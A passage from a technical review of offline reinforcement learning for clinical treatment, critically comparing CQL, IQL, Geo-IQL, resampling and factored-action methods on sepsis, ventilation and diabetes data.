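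They measured each policy's value with a version of FQE, and its coverage with a network that estimates how likely a state-action pair is, based on the records. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Policy | Estimated value | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | not reported |
| IQL | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| CQL | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| EDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

The ranking by value is the reverse of the ranking by coverage. EDAC may have found better treatments, or FQE may have overestimated the value of the treatments least represented in the data. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that FQE can overestimate under large distribution shift, and they consider IQL the policy clinicians are most likely to accept.

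CQL's poor coverage may come mostly from how its actions were converted rather than from its penalty. CQL chose ranges instead of exact settings, so to compare it with the other methods, the researchers replaced each range with its most common value. The same conversion lowered IQL's coverage from −0.38 to −35.99. It can't explain EDAC's poor coverage, because EDAC chose exact settings from the start.

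The study also casts doubt on the common practice of plotting a policy's actions over all patients to show that it is safe. In such plots, the tidal volumes that the learned policies chose looked much like the clinicians'. The match for individual patients was far worse, with a tidal volume coverage of −11.77 for IQL and −167.77 for EDAC. The plots can't reveal this problem because they don't show which patients received which volumes. Yousuf and colleagues cite DeepVent as an example of a study relying on them.

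Later work has applied CQL to other data and tested it in other ways. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to choose calories, protein and water for over 11,000 tube-fed patients in MIMIC-IV. The data contained 51 of the 64 possible combinations. They estimated mortality at 18.8 percent under the learned policy and 22.8 percent under clinicians. Patients whose feeding was further from the policy died more often, but distance from a random policy was not associated with mortality. This is encouraging, but the association may arise because patients who tolerate feeding badly both depart from any sensible plan and die more often. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines CQL with a network that reads the patient's history, and tests the policy on a digital twin, a simulated patient that can respond to settings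 no clinician chose.

### Geometric pessimism in sepsis

Wanjari's method, Geo-IQL, measures how unfamiliar each recorded combination of patient state and treatment is by its average distance to its 10 nearest neighbours. The 30 percent of records with the shortest average distances receive no penalty. For the others, the method subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with this distance. It then runs implicit Q-learning as usual. Because the records never change, it can calculate all the penalties once, before training.

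The justification assumes that the true value changes by at most $L^*$ per unit of distance, that the learned value changes by at most $\hat L$, and that the learned value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth at recorded points. At distance $d$ from the nearest record, the error is then at most $(\hat L + L^*)\,d + \epsilon$, so subtracting that amount from the learned value gives a lower bound on the true value. In the original dose example, the fitted line rises by 0.2 per dose, while the truth falls from 0.5 at dose 2 to −0.6 at dose 4, or 0.55 per dose. The formula gives $(0.2 + 0.55) \times 2 = 1.5$, exactly the error at dose 4. But this calculation requires knowing how steeply the true value falls beyond dose 2, and the records don't contain that information.

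This argument also does not match the algorithm, because it concerns treatments missing from the records, while Geo-IQL calculates penalties only for recorded ones and implicit Q-learning never evaluates any others. The method therefore lowers the value of unusual recorded decisions, including those that worked.

On the Hopper task, Geo-IQL scored 98.9 on mixed-quality data, compared with 80.1 for plain IQL and 82.6 for CQL, and its results varied much less between training runs. On two other robots it was about level with plain IQL. The sepsis experiment used MIMIC-III and the 25-action grid:

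| Measure | IQL | Geo-IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance with clinicians | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Concordance in the last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Estimated gain over the clinician's action | −0.017 | +0.014 |
| Average deviation in vasopressor dose | 0.496 | 0.572 |

Wanjari concludes that plain IQL collapsed into behaviour cloning, while Geo-IQL actively improved on clinicians' decisions. The evidence for improvement is weak. The estimated gain is the difference between two values from the policy's own network, so overestimating the value of the policy's preferred action would also produce a gain. The study included no off-policy evaluation of survival and no comparison with CQL on the sepsis data. Higher concordance in the last steps is hard to interpret because those steps include the final treatment of patients who died.

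### Does pessimism only reproduce current practice?

With a large $\alpha$, CQL ends up recommending what clinicians usually do because it lowers the value of actions they rarely take. This is why it chooses dose 0 in the example. Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL maximises the return estimated from the records minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy, so it has much in common with the KL-regularised methods.

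The objection doesn't apply to pessimism in general. Jin and colleagues stress that their method doesn't require the learned policy to stay close to the behaviour policy. In the dose example with 4,000 patients, dose 3 has the highest lower confidence bound and is selected, although clinicians gave it to only 5 percent of patients. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' theory, pessimism resembles imitation when the data come from an expert, and is a way to find the better decisions when they don't.

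Kumar and colleagues' experiments partly support this. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Data | Behaviour cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert only | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| Medium-sized maze, with parts of routes to combine | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Robotic hand with a pen, human demonstrations | 34.4 | 37.5 |
| Robotic hand with a pen, demonstrations and a cloned policy | 56.9 | 39.2 |

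CQL did no better than cloning on expert data, but it did much better on data that mixed good and bad decisions, because cloning copied both. Its advantage was small on human demonstrations, and it did worse than cloning on the last data set. A second version of CQL scored 55.8 and 40.3 on the two pen tasks, so the details of the penalty also matter. Because clinicians don't treat patients at random, the large gains on half-random data are a poor guide to what CQL could achieve in a hospital.

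The clinical studies can't settle the matter. DeepVent had a higher estimated value than cloning, and all three of Yousuf and colleagues' policies had higher estimated values than the clinicians, but FQE produced those estimates from the same kind of records. Wanjari's claim that IQL collapsed into cloning rests on 69 percent concordance with clinicians and a slightly negative estimated gain. He didn't train a cloned policy on the sepsis data, so nobody knows whether one would have agreed with clinicians more or less often.

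## Rare and common actions in clinical data

How closely a pessimistic policy follows current practice depends on how unevenly clinicians use treatments. In one diabetes registry, the most common decision accounts for 64 percent of the records and the least common for 0.01 percent. When the data have such large differences, known as action imbalance, an algorithm without pessimism tends to choose rare treatments that did well by chance, while a pessimistic algorithm tends to reject rare treatments that are better than the usual one.

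### Lucky results and rejected treatments

In a constructed example, 80 percent of patients survive on a common treatment with 10,000 records. There are also ten rare treatments with four records each, and only 60 percent of patients survive on any of them. A rare treatment can rank first only if all four of its patients survived, because three out of four is just 75 percent. The probability of this is $0.6^4 \approx 0.13$ for each rare treatment, and for at least one of the ten it is

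$$1 - (1 - 0.1296)^{10} \approx 0.75 .$$

An algorithm that picks the highest average therefore recommends an inferior treatment three times out of four. Expected survival under its recommendations is about 65 percent, compared with 80 percent for always giving the common treatment. The error is maximisation bias, which occurs here even though the data are complete and every average is unbiased. It affects the rare treatments because an average over four patients varies so much. With 40 records for each rare treatment, the probability of a wrong choice would drop to about 4 percent.

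Subtracting $1/\sqrt{N}$ from each estimate, where $N$ is the number of records, solves this problem. A perfect result in four patients is then worth $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, while the common treatment keeps $0.8 - 0.01 = 0.79$. But suppose that 90 percent of patients survive on one rare treatment and that its records show exactly this rate. It ranks first only if

$$0.9 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} > 0.79, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N > \frac{1}{0.11^2} \approx 82.6 .$$

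The policy rejects the better treatment until the data contain 83 records of it. If clinicians give that treatment to one patient in 1,000, this takes more than 80,000 patients in much the same state. Halving the penalty would lower the requirement to 23 records and still reject treatments that look good only by chance, but cutting it to a quarter would make the policy accept them again. The best setting depends on how good the rare treatments really are, which can't be determined from the records.

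*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies this trade-off for a single decision. It compares rules that add $c/\sqrt{N}$ to each average, with $c$ negative for pessimism, zero for taking the highest average and positive for optimism. In the worst case, all these rules perform equally well up to logarithmic factors, provided $c$ is not too large in either direction. The paper also proves that no rule can be close to the best possible in every situation.

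Pessimism does well if at least one good treatment has many records, while optimism does better if clinicians have thoroughly tested all the bad treatments and neglected the good ones. If the set of well-recorded treatments is random, pessimism has a better error bound than optimism at least 96 percent of the time with 25 actions. Clinicians don't choose at random, and the case for pessimism is stronger if they mostly choose well and weakest where a poor treatment has become routine.

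### The sickest sepsis patients

Rare actions are often concentrated among rare patients. Few sepsis patients have a SOFA score above 15, and this group receives high doses of vasopressor most often. Raghu and colleagues' Q-network performed poorly for these patients. *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to overestimated values for actions with little data. The paper uses the same network, reward and 25-action grid, and adds the CQL penalty with $\alpha = 0.1$.

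Plots of how often each policy chose each dose combination show that the CQL policy, like physicians, gave little vasopressor to patients with low and medium SOFA scores and high doses to those with high scores. In the high-score group, its choices were closer to the physicians' than the plain Q-network's were. Mortality was lowest among patients whose recorded doses matched the policy's recommendations.

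This is evidence that the model's choices resemble those of physicians, which is what the CQL penalty is designed to produce. These plots, like the pooled plots in the ventilator studies, don't show whether the right patients received the high doses. The mortality pattern could also arise because patients who needed unusual doses were sicker to begin with. Kaushik and colleagues did no off-policy evaluation and say one is necessary before anyone uses the model in a hospital.

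*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2023) argues that CQL has a more general problem with rare states because it applies the same degree of pessimism everywhere, whereas a policy should stay close to the recorded decisions where data are scarce and depart from them where data are plentiful. The argument depends on rarely visited states containing mostly expert decisions, which may not hold for the sickest patients, because clinicians are often least certain how to treat them.

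### Resampling the records

*Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed clinical study of action imbalance. Its main data set covers 1,302,461 outpatient visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit, the policy can keep the current drugs unchanged, raise their doses, lower their doses, or add a drug from one of ten groups, for a total of 13 actions. The state has 55 variables.

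The reward is 1 if the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, is at or below 7 percent at the next visit. It falls by 2 for an episode of severe low blood sugar and by 4 for a complication or death. "No change" is the most common action, at 64.0 percent of visits. Clinicians chose it at 51.2 percent of visits with HbA1c above the target, and some of those choices may have been mistakes.

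To reduce the imbalance, the researchers changed how often each action appears in the training data. Let $\sigma$ be the average number of records per action and $K$ a setting. They tried three schemes, always sampling with replacement:

- Undersampling cuts every action with more than $K\sigma$ records down to $K\sigma$.
- Oversampling repeats records of every action with fewer than $K\sigma$ until it has $K\sigma$.
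- The combined scheme gives every action exactly $\sigma$ records.

They trained CQL on each version and compared it with ordinary CQL and Double DQN. The value score is an estimate from reweighted records, like the scores in the heparin study. Intensification is the share of visits with HbA1c above 7 percent where the policy raises a dose or adds a drug. The figures are means and standard deviations over three random splits of the patients.

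| Policy | Concordance (%) | Intensification (%) | Value score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 100 | 40.3 ± 0.1 | −6.7 ± 3.5 |
| Double DQN | 1.5 ± 0.0 | 97.5 ± 0.3 | −3.1 ± 1.6 |
| CQL, $\alpha = 1$ | 62.5 ± 0.3 | 37.8 ± 0.7 | 3.7 ± 1.0 |
| CQL, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 50.7 ± 0.2 | 57.5 ± 4.1 | 5.5 ± 1.0 |
| CQL, undersampling | 43.6 ± 0.2 | 73.5 ± 3.2 | 5.1 ± 1.1 |
| CQL, oversampling | 61.5 ± 0.5 | 40.8 ± 1.6 | 4.1 ± 1.4 |
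| CQL, combined scheme | 41.3 ± 0.5 | 76.1 ± 10.1 | 5.7 ± 0.4 |

Both errors from the constructed example seem to appear here. Double DQN matched clinicians' choices at 1.5 percent of visits, whereas choosing among the 13 actions at random would give 7.7 percent. It mostly recommended adding new drugs, which clinicians seldom did. CQL with $\alpha = 1$, by contrast, intensified treatment slightly less often than clinicians. Its concordance of 62.5 percent is below the 64.0 percent that a policy of never changing treatment would reach.

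Resampling moved CQL away from "no change", as intended, but whether this improved the policy is less clear. Double DQN has by far the highest intensification rate, so a high rate alone does not show good treatment. The combined scheme's value score is only 0.2 above that of CQL with $\alpha = 0.1$, much less than the spread between splits. Nambiar and colleagues conclude that resampling outperforms tuning $\alpha$, but the value scores do not establish this. The undersampling row reports concordance for $K = 1.2$ but the other two figures for $K = 0.4$.

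CQL's positive scores don't support the researchers' inference that its recommendations would not lead to complications or deaths on average. Under this reward, a patient with five visits on target and one complication would still have a positive total of $5 - 4 = 1$, ignoring discounting.

### Safety rules for diabetes drugs

The study also checked how often each policy followed four prescribing rules, each of which forbids adding one type of drug for certain patients. The rules exclude metformin when kidney function (eGFR) is below 30, SGLT2 inhibitors when it is below 45, GLP-1 drugs after pancreatitis, and sulphonylureas in patients over 70. The table shows the results in percent.

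| Policy | Metformin | SGLT2 inhibitors | GLP-1 drugs | Sulphonylureas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 99.6 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.0 |
| Double DQN | 90.0 ± 2.9 | 88.1 ± 3.0 | 94.3 ± 2.6 | 93.1 ± 0.7 |
| CQL, $\alpha = 1$ | 99.3 ± 0.1 | 99.6 ± 0.0 | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 98.7 ± 0.2 |
| CQL, undersampling | 99.0 ± 0.1 | 99.4 ± 0.1 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 95.4 ± 0.0 |
| CQL, oversampling | 99.2 ± 0.4 | 99.6 ± 0.1 | 99.9 ± 0.2 | 98.2 ± 0.3 |
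| CQL, combined scheme | 97.3 ± 0.5 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 93.1 ± 1.2 |

These percentages make the policies look better than they were, because each rule forbids only one of 13 actions. A policy that chose at random would obey each rule 92.3 percent of the time, about as often as Double DQN did. The combined scheme did no better than Double DQN on the rule for older patients, and broke it more than three times as often as clinicians did. Ordinary CQL probably obeyed the rules mainly because clinicians did, and resampling weakened this effect.

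A simple remedy is to remove forbidden actions and choose the highest-valued action that remains. With this rule, undersampling had the highest value score, at 5.8 ± 1.2, and the combined scheme dropped to 4.7 ± 1.7. The ranking of the resampling schemes therefore isn't stable.

### The sepsis results

The second data set was for the sepsis task, with 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III and 25 actions. The reward was +1 if the patient survived for 48 hours and −1 otherwise. According to the paper, the most common action, the lowest doses of both treatments, made up 27.1 percent of the records, and the least common made up 1.9 percent.

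The lower figure, 1.9 percent, may be a misprint. The combined scheme brings every action to 4 percent, so an action at 1.9 percent would become about 2.1 times as frequent. But the paper's largest reported increase is 23.69 times, which implies an original share of about 0.17 percent.

| Policy | Concordance (%) | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 100 | 0.095 ± 0.038 |
| CQL, $\alpha = 1$ | 30.1 ± 0.2 | 0.175 ± 0.018 |
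| CQL, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 31.3 ± 0.4 | 0.203 ± 0.075 |
| CQL, undersampling | 28.0 ± 0.5 | 0.191 ± 0.053 |
| CQL, oversampling | 28.5 ± 0.1 | 0.180 ± 0.044 |
| CQL, combined scheme | 25.3 ± 0.2 | 0.210 ± 0.035 |

The combined scheme scored 0.035 higher than ordinary CQL, a difference no larger than the combined scheme's standard deviation over three splits. It scored only 0.007 higher than CQL with $\alpha = 0.1$. Changing $K$ made a much larger difference, with undersampling scores ranging from 0.122 to 0.248. The sepsis results show that resampling changes the policy, but they are too noisy to show an improvement. The paper reports no Double DQN result for sepsis.

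### What resampling does to the penalty

CQL's closed form, derived in the discussion of pessimism, shows how resampling works. Let $w_a$ be the factor by which resampling changes the share of action $a$. Nambiar and colleagues replace the behaviour policy $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ in the CQL loss with $w_a \pi_b(a \mid s)$, so the terms for one state-action pair become

$$\alpha\big(\mu(a \mid s) - w_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\big)Q(s,a) + \tfrac12\, w_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\big(Q(s,a) - y(s,a)\big)^2 .$$

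Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{w_a\,\pi_b(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

A weight above 1 shrinks the deduction, and a weight below 1 enlarges it. Suppose $\mu$ is uniform over the 13 diabetes actions and the shares are the same in every state. For the rarest action, the deduction is

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1/13}{0.0001} - 1\right) \approx 768\,\alpha .$$

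A weight near 770 removes this action's deduction entirely, and the combined scheme gave the action a weight of 776. The deductions vanish for all 13 actions because every share now equals $\mu$, which leaves ordinary Q-learning on a balanced data set.

The next table applies the same calculation to each scheme. The ranges cover the values of $K$ that the researchers tried.

| Training data | Share of "no change" | Share of rarest action | Deduction for rarest action | Concordance |
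|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 0.01% | 768$\alpha$ | 62.5% |
| Undersampling | 17–25% | 0.03–0.06% | 138$\alpha$–281$\alpha$ | 36.6–43.6% |
| Oversampling | 42–52% | 2.5–4.1% | 0.9$\alpha$–2.0$\alpha$ | 61.5–61.9% |
| Combined scheme | 7.7% | 7.7% | about 0 | 41.3% |

Oversampling removed nearly all of the deduction for the rarest action but barely changed concordance. Undersampling left a very large deduction but changed the policy substantially. The policy therefore seems to change mainly because "no change" becomes less dominant, and much less because the deduction for the rarest treatments shrinks. This is reassuring because there is little evidence on those treatments.

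About 130 visits in the whole registry involve the rarest action. The training set contains 60 percent of patients, and so about 78 of these visits, each of which the combined scheme repeats roughly 770 times. If the 78 visits involved 20 different kinds of patient, there would be about four per kind, as in the first constructed example. If all four patients of one kind happened to survive, the scheme would turn them into about 3,000 training examples without adding any information.

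The trained CQL models still keep some pessimism after balancing, because their $\mu$ favours actions with high estimated values. If $\mu$ gave the rarest action a probability of 0.3, the deduction would be about $3{,}000\alpha$ before balancing and $2.9\alpha$ after. But the deduction after balancing depends only on the action's high estimated value and no longer on how little data there is for it.

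CQL's penalty is still worth correcting because it depends on an action's share of the records, not on how many records contain that action. But the combined scheme doesn't account for that count either. It gives every action the same share, whether the action has 78 training visits or 78,000.

### What stays the same and what changes

Resampling draws at random from the records of each action, so it does not change the probabilities of each reward and next state given the current state and action. If the values were stored in a table and learned without a penalty, the estimates would therefore be the same on average.

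Resampling can help a neural network because the extra weight on rare actions counters training mismatch, the network's tendency to fit common actions more closely than rare ones.

Resampling changes how often each kind of patient appears and how well the data seem to support each action. In a constructed example, clinicians choose between "no change" and insulin for 900 stable and 100 unstable patients. The combined scheme then gives each action 500 records.

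| | Stable patients | Unstable patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original records: no change, insulin | 890, 10 | 50, 50 |
| After resampling: no change, insulin | 473, 83 | 27, 417 |
| Share of insulin, before and after | 1%, 15% | 50%, 94% |

Weighting raises the share of unstable patients from 10 to 44 percent of the data. The two actions were equally common in their state in the original data, but "no change" now looks rare. With a uniform $\mu$, CQL would deduct $7.3\alpha$ from the value of "no change", up from nothing before weighting. The weights balance the actions across all patients, which can create an imbalance within a particular state.

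The example also shows that the formula with $w_a \pi_b(a \mid s)$ is an approximation. Insulin's weight is $500/60 \approx 8.3$, so multiplying it by the original 50 percent would give a probability above 4. The correct share of each action in a state is $w_a \pi_b(a \mid s)$ divided by the sum of these products over all actions. If every patient in a state received "no change", resampling leaves the share of "no change" at 100 percent and adds no evidence about alternatives.

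Resampling can easily distort the results of methods that rely on counts or frequencies. In the diabetes registry, the rarest action would pass any BCQ threshold below 1 in a state where resampling had made it as common as "no change". A penalty of $1/\sqrt{N}$ would shrink by a factor of about 28 if $N$ included the copies. SPIBB would also count the copies as evidence. These methods should therefore use the original counts even if the network trains on resampled data.

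Other researchers resample by quality instead of by action. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2023) points out that an algorithm that stays close to mostly poor data has to imitate poor actions. Its method keeps the policy close only to the good part of the data, and it improved performance on 72 imbalanced benchmark data sets. In a hospital, however, the records with the best outcomes often belong to patients who were less ill before treatment, so good outcomes are an unreliable sign of good treatment.

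### Sharing data between drug combinations

Some actions are rare only because they combine several treatments. Few patients may have received a high dose of vasopressor with a moderate amount of fluid, though many received one or the other. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, use this by writing the value of a combination as a sum:

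$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d(s,a_d).$$

Here $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_D)$ is the combination, and each $q_d$ depends on the full patient state but only one treatment. For the sepsis grid, the network has 10 outputs, five for fluid and five for vasopressor, instead of 25. Data from every patient who received a given vasopressor dose help to estimate its effect, whatever their fluid dose.

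In a hypothetical example, survival is 60 percent with neither treatment, 70 percent with fluid alone and 65 percent with vasopressor alone. Adding the two gains to the 60 percent baseline gives a prediction of 75 percent with both, even if no patient received both. That prediction is right only if neither treatment changes the other's effect on survival.

Tang and colleagues prove that the sum is exact under three conditions. The patient's state must divide into separate aspects, each responding to only one treatment; the reward must be a sum over those aspects; and the policy must choose each treatment using only the aspect that responds to it. None of these conditions is necessary, but no other way to guarantee the result is known. For sepsis, they argue that fluids and vasopressors raise blood pressure by different mechanisms, so any interference should be small.

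Beeson, Ireland and Montana (2024), in *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces*, explain why this approach can also reduce overestimation. They average the separate values instead of summing them. An unrecorded combination may consist entirely of recorded parts, so fewer of the network's outputs have no data behind them. The maximum is also taken over fewer options. In the earlier example with 25 equally good actions, the highest estimate was on average 1.97 standard deviations too high. With errors of the same size, the average of two maxima over five options each is only 1.16 standard deviations too high.

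Having every dose of each treatment in the records is not always enough to estimate the effect of an unrecorded combination. If clinicians always raise fluid and vasopressor together, only the five combinations on the diagonal of the grid occur. All ten individual doses are recorded, but the data can't show which treatment produced the effect, so the estimate for a high vasopressor dose without fluid is arbitrary. This is a realistic concern in sepsis, because sicker patients tend to receive more of both.

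### Simulated and recorded sepsis patients

Tang and colleagues first tested their method in a sepsis simulator, where they could run each finished policy. A policy could independently give or withhold antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, making eight combinations. Antibiotics and vasopressors both affected blood pressure, so the conditions for an exact sum did not fully hold.

When the simulated patients were treated at random, the factored method did better than the ordinary one with fewer than about 5,000 patients. With much more data, the ordinary method overtook it, because chance errors shrink as records accumulate but the error from the factored method's wrong formula doesn't. When the data never contained the best action, the ordinary method did poorly even with large samples, while the factored method could still infer that action's value from its parts. The researchers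 chose when to stop training by checking each policy's true performance, which nobody could do with hospital records.

They then added the factored values to discrete BCQ, with a threshold of 0.5, and trained it on 19,287 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Ordinary BCQ almost never recommended more than 500 millilitres of fluid in four hours, whereas factored BCQ recommended such volumes more often, and clinicians gave them more often. Guidelines recommend large volumes for some critically ill patients, so the factored policy is more plausible here. Patients who received large volumes also differed more from one another, so separate estimates for each treatment combination are especially unreliable for them.

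Factored BCQ had an estimated survival score of 91.6 ± 2.1, compared with 90.3 ± 0.5 for clinicians, on a scale where 100 means every patient survived for 48 hours. The difference is smaller than the standard error of factored BCQ's score. Factored BCQ also scored higher than ordinary BCQ, but its estimate has an effective sample size of 178, out of 2,894 test patients. The simulator results are better evidence that factoring helps with rare combinations.

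### When drugs interact

The sum leaves out interactions, and the resulting bias depends on how many patients received each combination. In a hypothetical example adapted from Tang and colleagues' paper, drug A and drug B each raise survival by 10 percentage points on their own. Together they raise it by 5, which is 15 points less than the sum of their separate effects. The table shows the best-fitting sum for two data sets.

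| Treatment | True gain | Estimate, equal numbers of records | Estimate, 10 records for both drugs and 1,000 for each other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 3.75 | 0.1 |
| Drug A | 10 | 6.25 | 9.9 |
| Drug B | 10 | 6.25 | 9.9 |
| Both | 5 | 8.75 | 19.6 |

In both cases the policy gives both drugs, although either drug alone would be better. With equal numbers of records, the fit spreads the missing 15 points evenly over the four options. When the combination is rare, the fit closely matches the three common options, and about 97 percent of the error falls on the combination. The fit then overestimates a treatment with little data by nearly 15 points, an error much like the one for dose 4.

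An interaction that reinforces the drugs' separate effects doesn't change which treatment is chosen. If A and B together raised survival by 25 points, the sum of their separate effects would be wrong but would still rank the combination first. Tang and colleagues therefore advise against using their method when drugs work against each other. Since many drug interactions are known, they suggest adding a separate term for each one or estimating every combination on its own.

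*BraVE* (Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2024) keeps a separate value for each complete combination of treatments. To search them faster, it arranges the combinations in a tree, with one treatment decided at each level. At each step, a neural network estimates the value of the current combination and the highest value available down each branch. The search follows the branch with the highest estimate and stops when no branch's estimate is higher than the current combination's, so it evaluates only a small fraction of the combinations.

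BraVE scored up to 20 times higher than earlier methods, including a factored version of BCQ, on simulated navigation tasks with up to four million combinations of moves. The tasks were designed so that moves that help separately can be harmful together, so the results are weak evidence of how often such interactions matter in medicine. To limit overestimation, BraVE's tree contains only combinations recorded in the data. BraVE therefore can't recommend a new combination of familiar drugs, and a combination that only four patients received can still look perfect by chance.

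## Clinicians' errors in the training data

Nambiar and colleagues list several reasons why clinicians give suboptimal treatments: lack of time or resources, inexperience, poor communication, patients' preferences, and trials with conflicting results. Such treatments can outnumber the best ones in the data. A reward based on survival or blood sugar may count respecting a patient's preference as an error, even though it isn't one.

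### Slips, habits, disagreements and recording errors

A slip is an occasional, unintended choice, such as picking the wrong drug from a list. It may harm the patient, but it also provides data on a treatment that clinicians would not have chosen deliberately. For example, if clinicians mean to give drug A to 10,000 similar patients and 2 percent receive drug B by mistake, the 200 patients on B are enough to estimate its survival rate with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. The records also include how those patients were treated afterward, which provides some evidence on how to recover from the mistake. The estimate is unbiased only if slips are unrelated to the patients' condition. If slips happen mostly in emergencies, drug B will look worse than it is.

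A habit shared by clinicians has the opposite effect, because it removes alternatives from the data. In the diabetes registry, clinicians left treatment unchanged at about half of the visits with blood sugar above the target, so these visits can still be compared with the other half. If they had never changed treatment at such visits, no algorithm could learn from the records whether a higher dose would have helped.

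When clinicians treat similar patients differently, an algorithm can compare the treatments. The comparison is best when chance decides which doctor a patient gets, for example through the shift rota.

With a recording error, the patient received one dose and the record shows another, so the algorithm attributes the outcome to the wrong action. Suppose 10,000 patients receive a standard dose and 80 percent survive, while 20 patients receive ten times as much and 30 percent survive. If staff misplace the decimal point in 1 percent of the standard entries, 100 patients join the high-dose group on paper, and its apparent survival rate becomes

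$$\frac{100 \times 0.8 + 20 \times 0.3}{120} \approx 72\% .$$

The estimate for the standard dose barely changes, so recording errors distort the estimates for rare actions most. Pessimism also offers less protection than usual, because the high dose now seems to have 120 patients and a penalty of $1/\sqrt{N}$ falls from 0.22 to 0.09. Collecting more records doesn't help, since the number of false entries grows along with the number of true ones.

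### How a pull towards clinicians imports their mistakes

Methods that keep a policy close to the clinicians' choices also keep it close to their mistakes. In another constructed example, clinicians give the better of two treatments, with a value of 0.9, to 10 percent of patients, and the worse one, with a value of 0.5, to the other 90 percent. The KL-regularised policy multiplies each treatment's frequency by $\exp(Q/\lambda)$, so

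$$\frac{\pi(\text{better})}{\pi(\text{worse})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{0.9 - 0.5}{\lambda}\right).$$

The table gives the resulting policies. Its last column shows what patients would obtain if the true value were 0.3 instead of the estimated 0.9.

| Policy | Share given the treatment rated 0.9 | Average value if 0.9 is correct | Average value if the truth is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
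| Clinicians | 10% | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 14% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 20% | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 86% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Highest estimate only | 100% | 0.90 | 0.30 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the policy repeats the clinicians' mistake for 80 percent of patients, even when its estimates are exactly right. The problem grows over a sequence of decisions. If the same choice came up three times in a row, fewer than 1 percent of patients would receive the better treatment every time, compared with 63 percent at a temperature of 0.1.

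A weak pull is just as risky when the estimate is wrong. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy gains 0.30 over the clinicians if the value of 0.9 is correct and loses 0.15 if it isn't. The formula can't distinguish a reliable estimate from an unreliable one because it includes the treatment's share of the records but not the number of patients who received it. If the true value is 0.3, which corresponds to 65 percent survival, chance alone would almost never raise the estimate to 0.9 with 100 patients. With only five, all would survive about 12 percent of the time, and the treatment would look perfect. A lower confidence bound would reflect this difference because it depends on the number of patients.

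### Imitation and reinforcement learning on imperfect data

In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar and colleagues worked out how much imperfect data harm each approach. Their bounds use the coverage number $C^*$, which equals 1 if the records come from the best policy and grows as they cover it less well. They assume that the total return never exceeds 1, as with a single reward for survival. With $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, $S$ states and $N$ recorded steps, the loss compared with the best policy is at most of the following order, ignoring logarithms:

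$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N}, \qquad \text{conservative RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^* S H}{N}} + \frac{C^* S H}{N}.$$

The first term for cloning is the loss from copying clinicians' mistakes. It does not contain $N$, so it stays the same however many patients the records include. At a discount factor of 0.95 and $C^* = 1.05$, it is 0.5, half the largest possible loss. Both terms for conservative reinforcement learning shrink as data accumulate.

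If the records come entirely from the best policy, no algorithm can improve on cloning in the worst case. With nearly perfect records, reinforcement learning can do better when few states are critical, meaning that only a few actions are good enough there. In the other states, it can use the rewards to find an acceptable action, while cloning reproduces the recorded mix of actions. The theorem requires critical states to make up at most about $1/H$ of those visited, or 5 percent at a discount factor of 0.95. A 13-step stay would then include less than one critical state on average, and nobody knows whether critical states are that rare in sepsis care.

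Errors in the data can even be an advantage. Kumar and colleagues prove that conservative reinforcement learning on imperfect data can have a better guarantee than cloning on the same amount of expert data, with a loss that grows with $\sqrt{H}$ instead of $H$. This requires every state-action pair that the best policy produces fairly often to also appear fairly often in the records. Data from an expert who occasionally acts at random can meet this condition, but the condition fails wherever all clinicians share a wrong habit.

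The experiments testing this idea used simulated robots that had to manipulate objects. The noisy data included failed attempts by a scripted expert that made random errors. The table gives success rates in percent, with equal amounts of expert and noisy data.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
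| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

The gains from noisy data are large, but CQL needed tuning to outperform cloning on expert data. Untuned CQL was often no better than cloning. The researchers tuned it without running the policies, for instance by adding regularisation when the estimated values became extremely negative.

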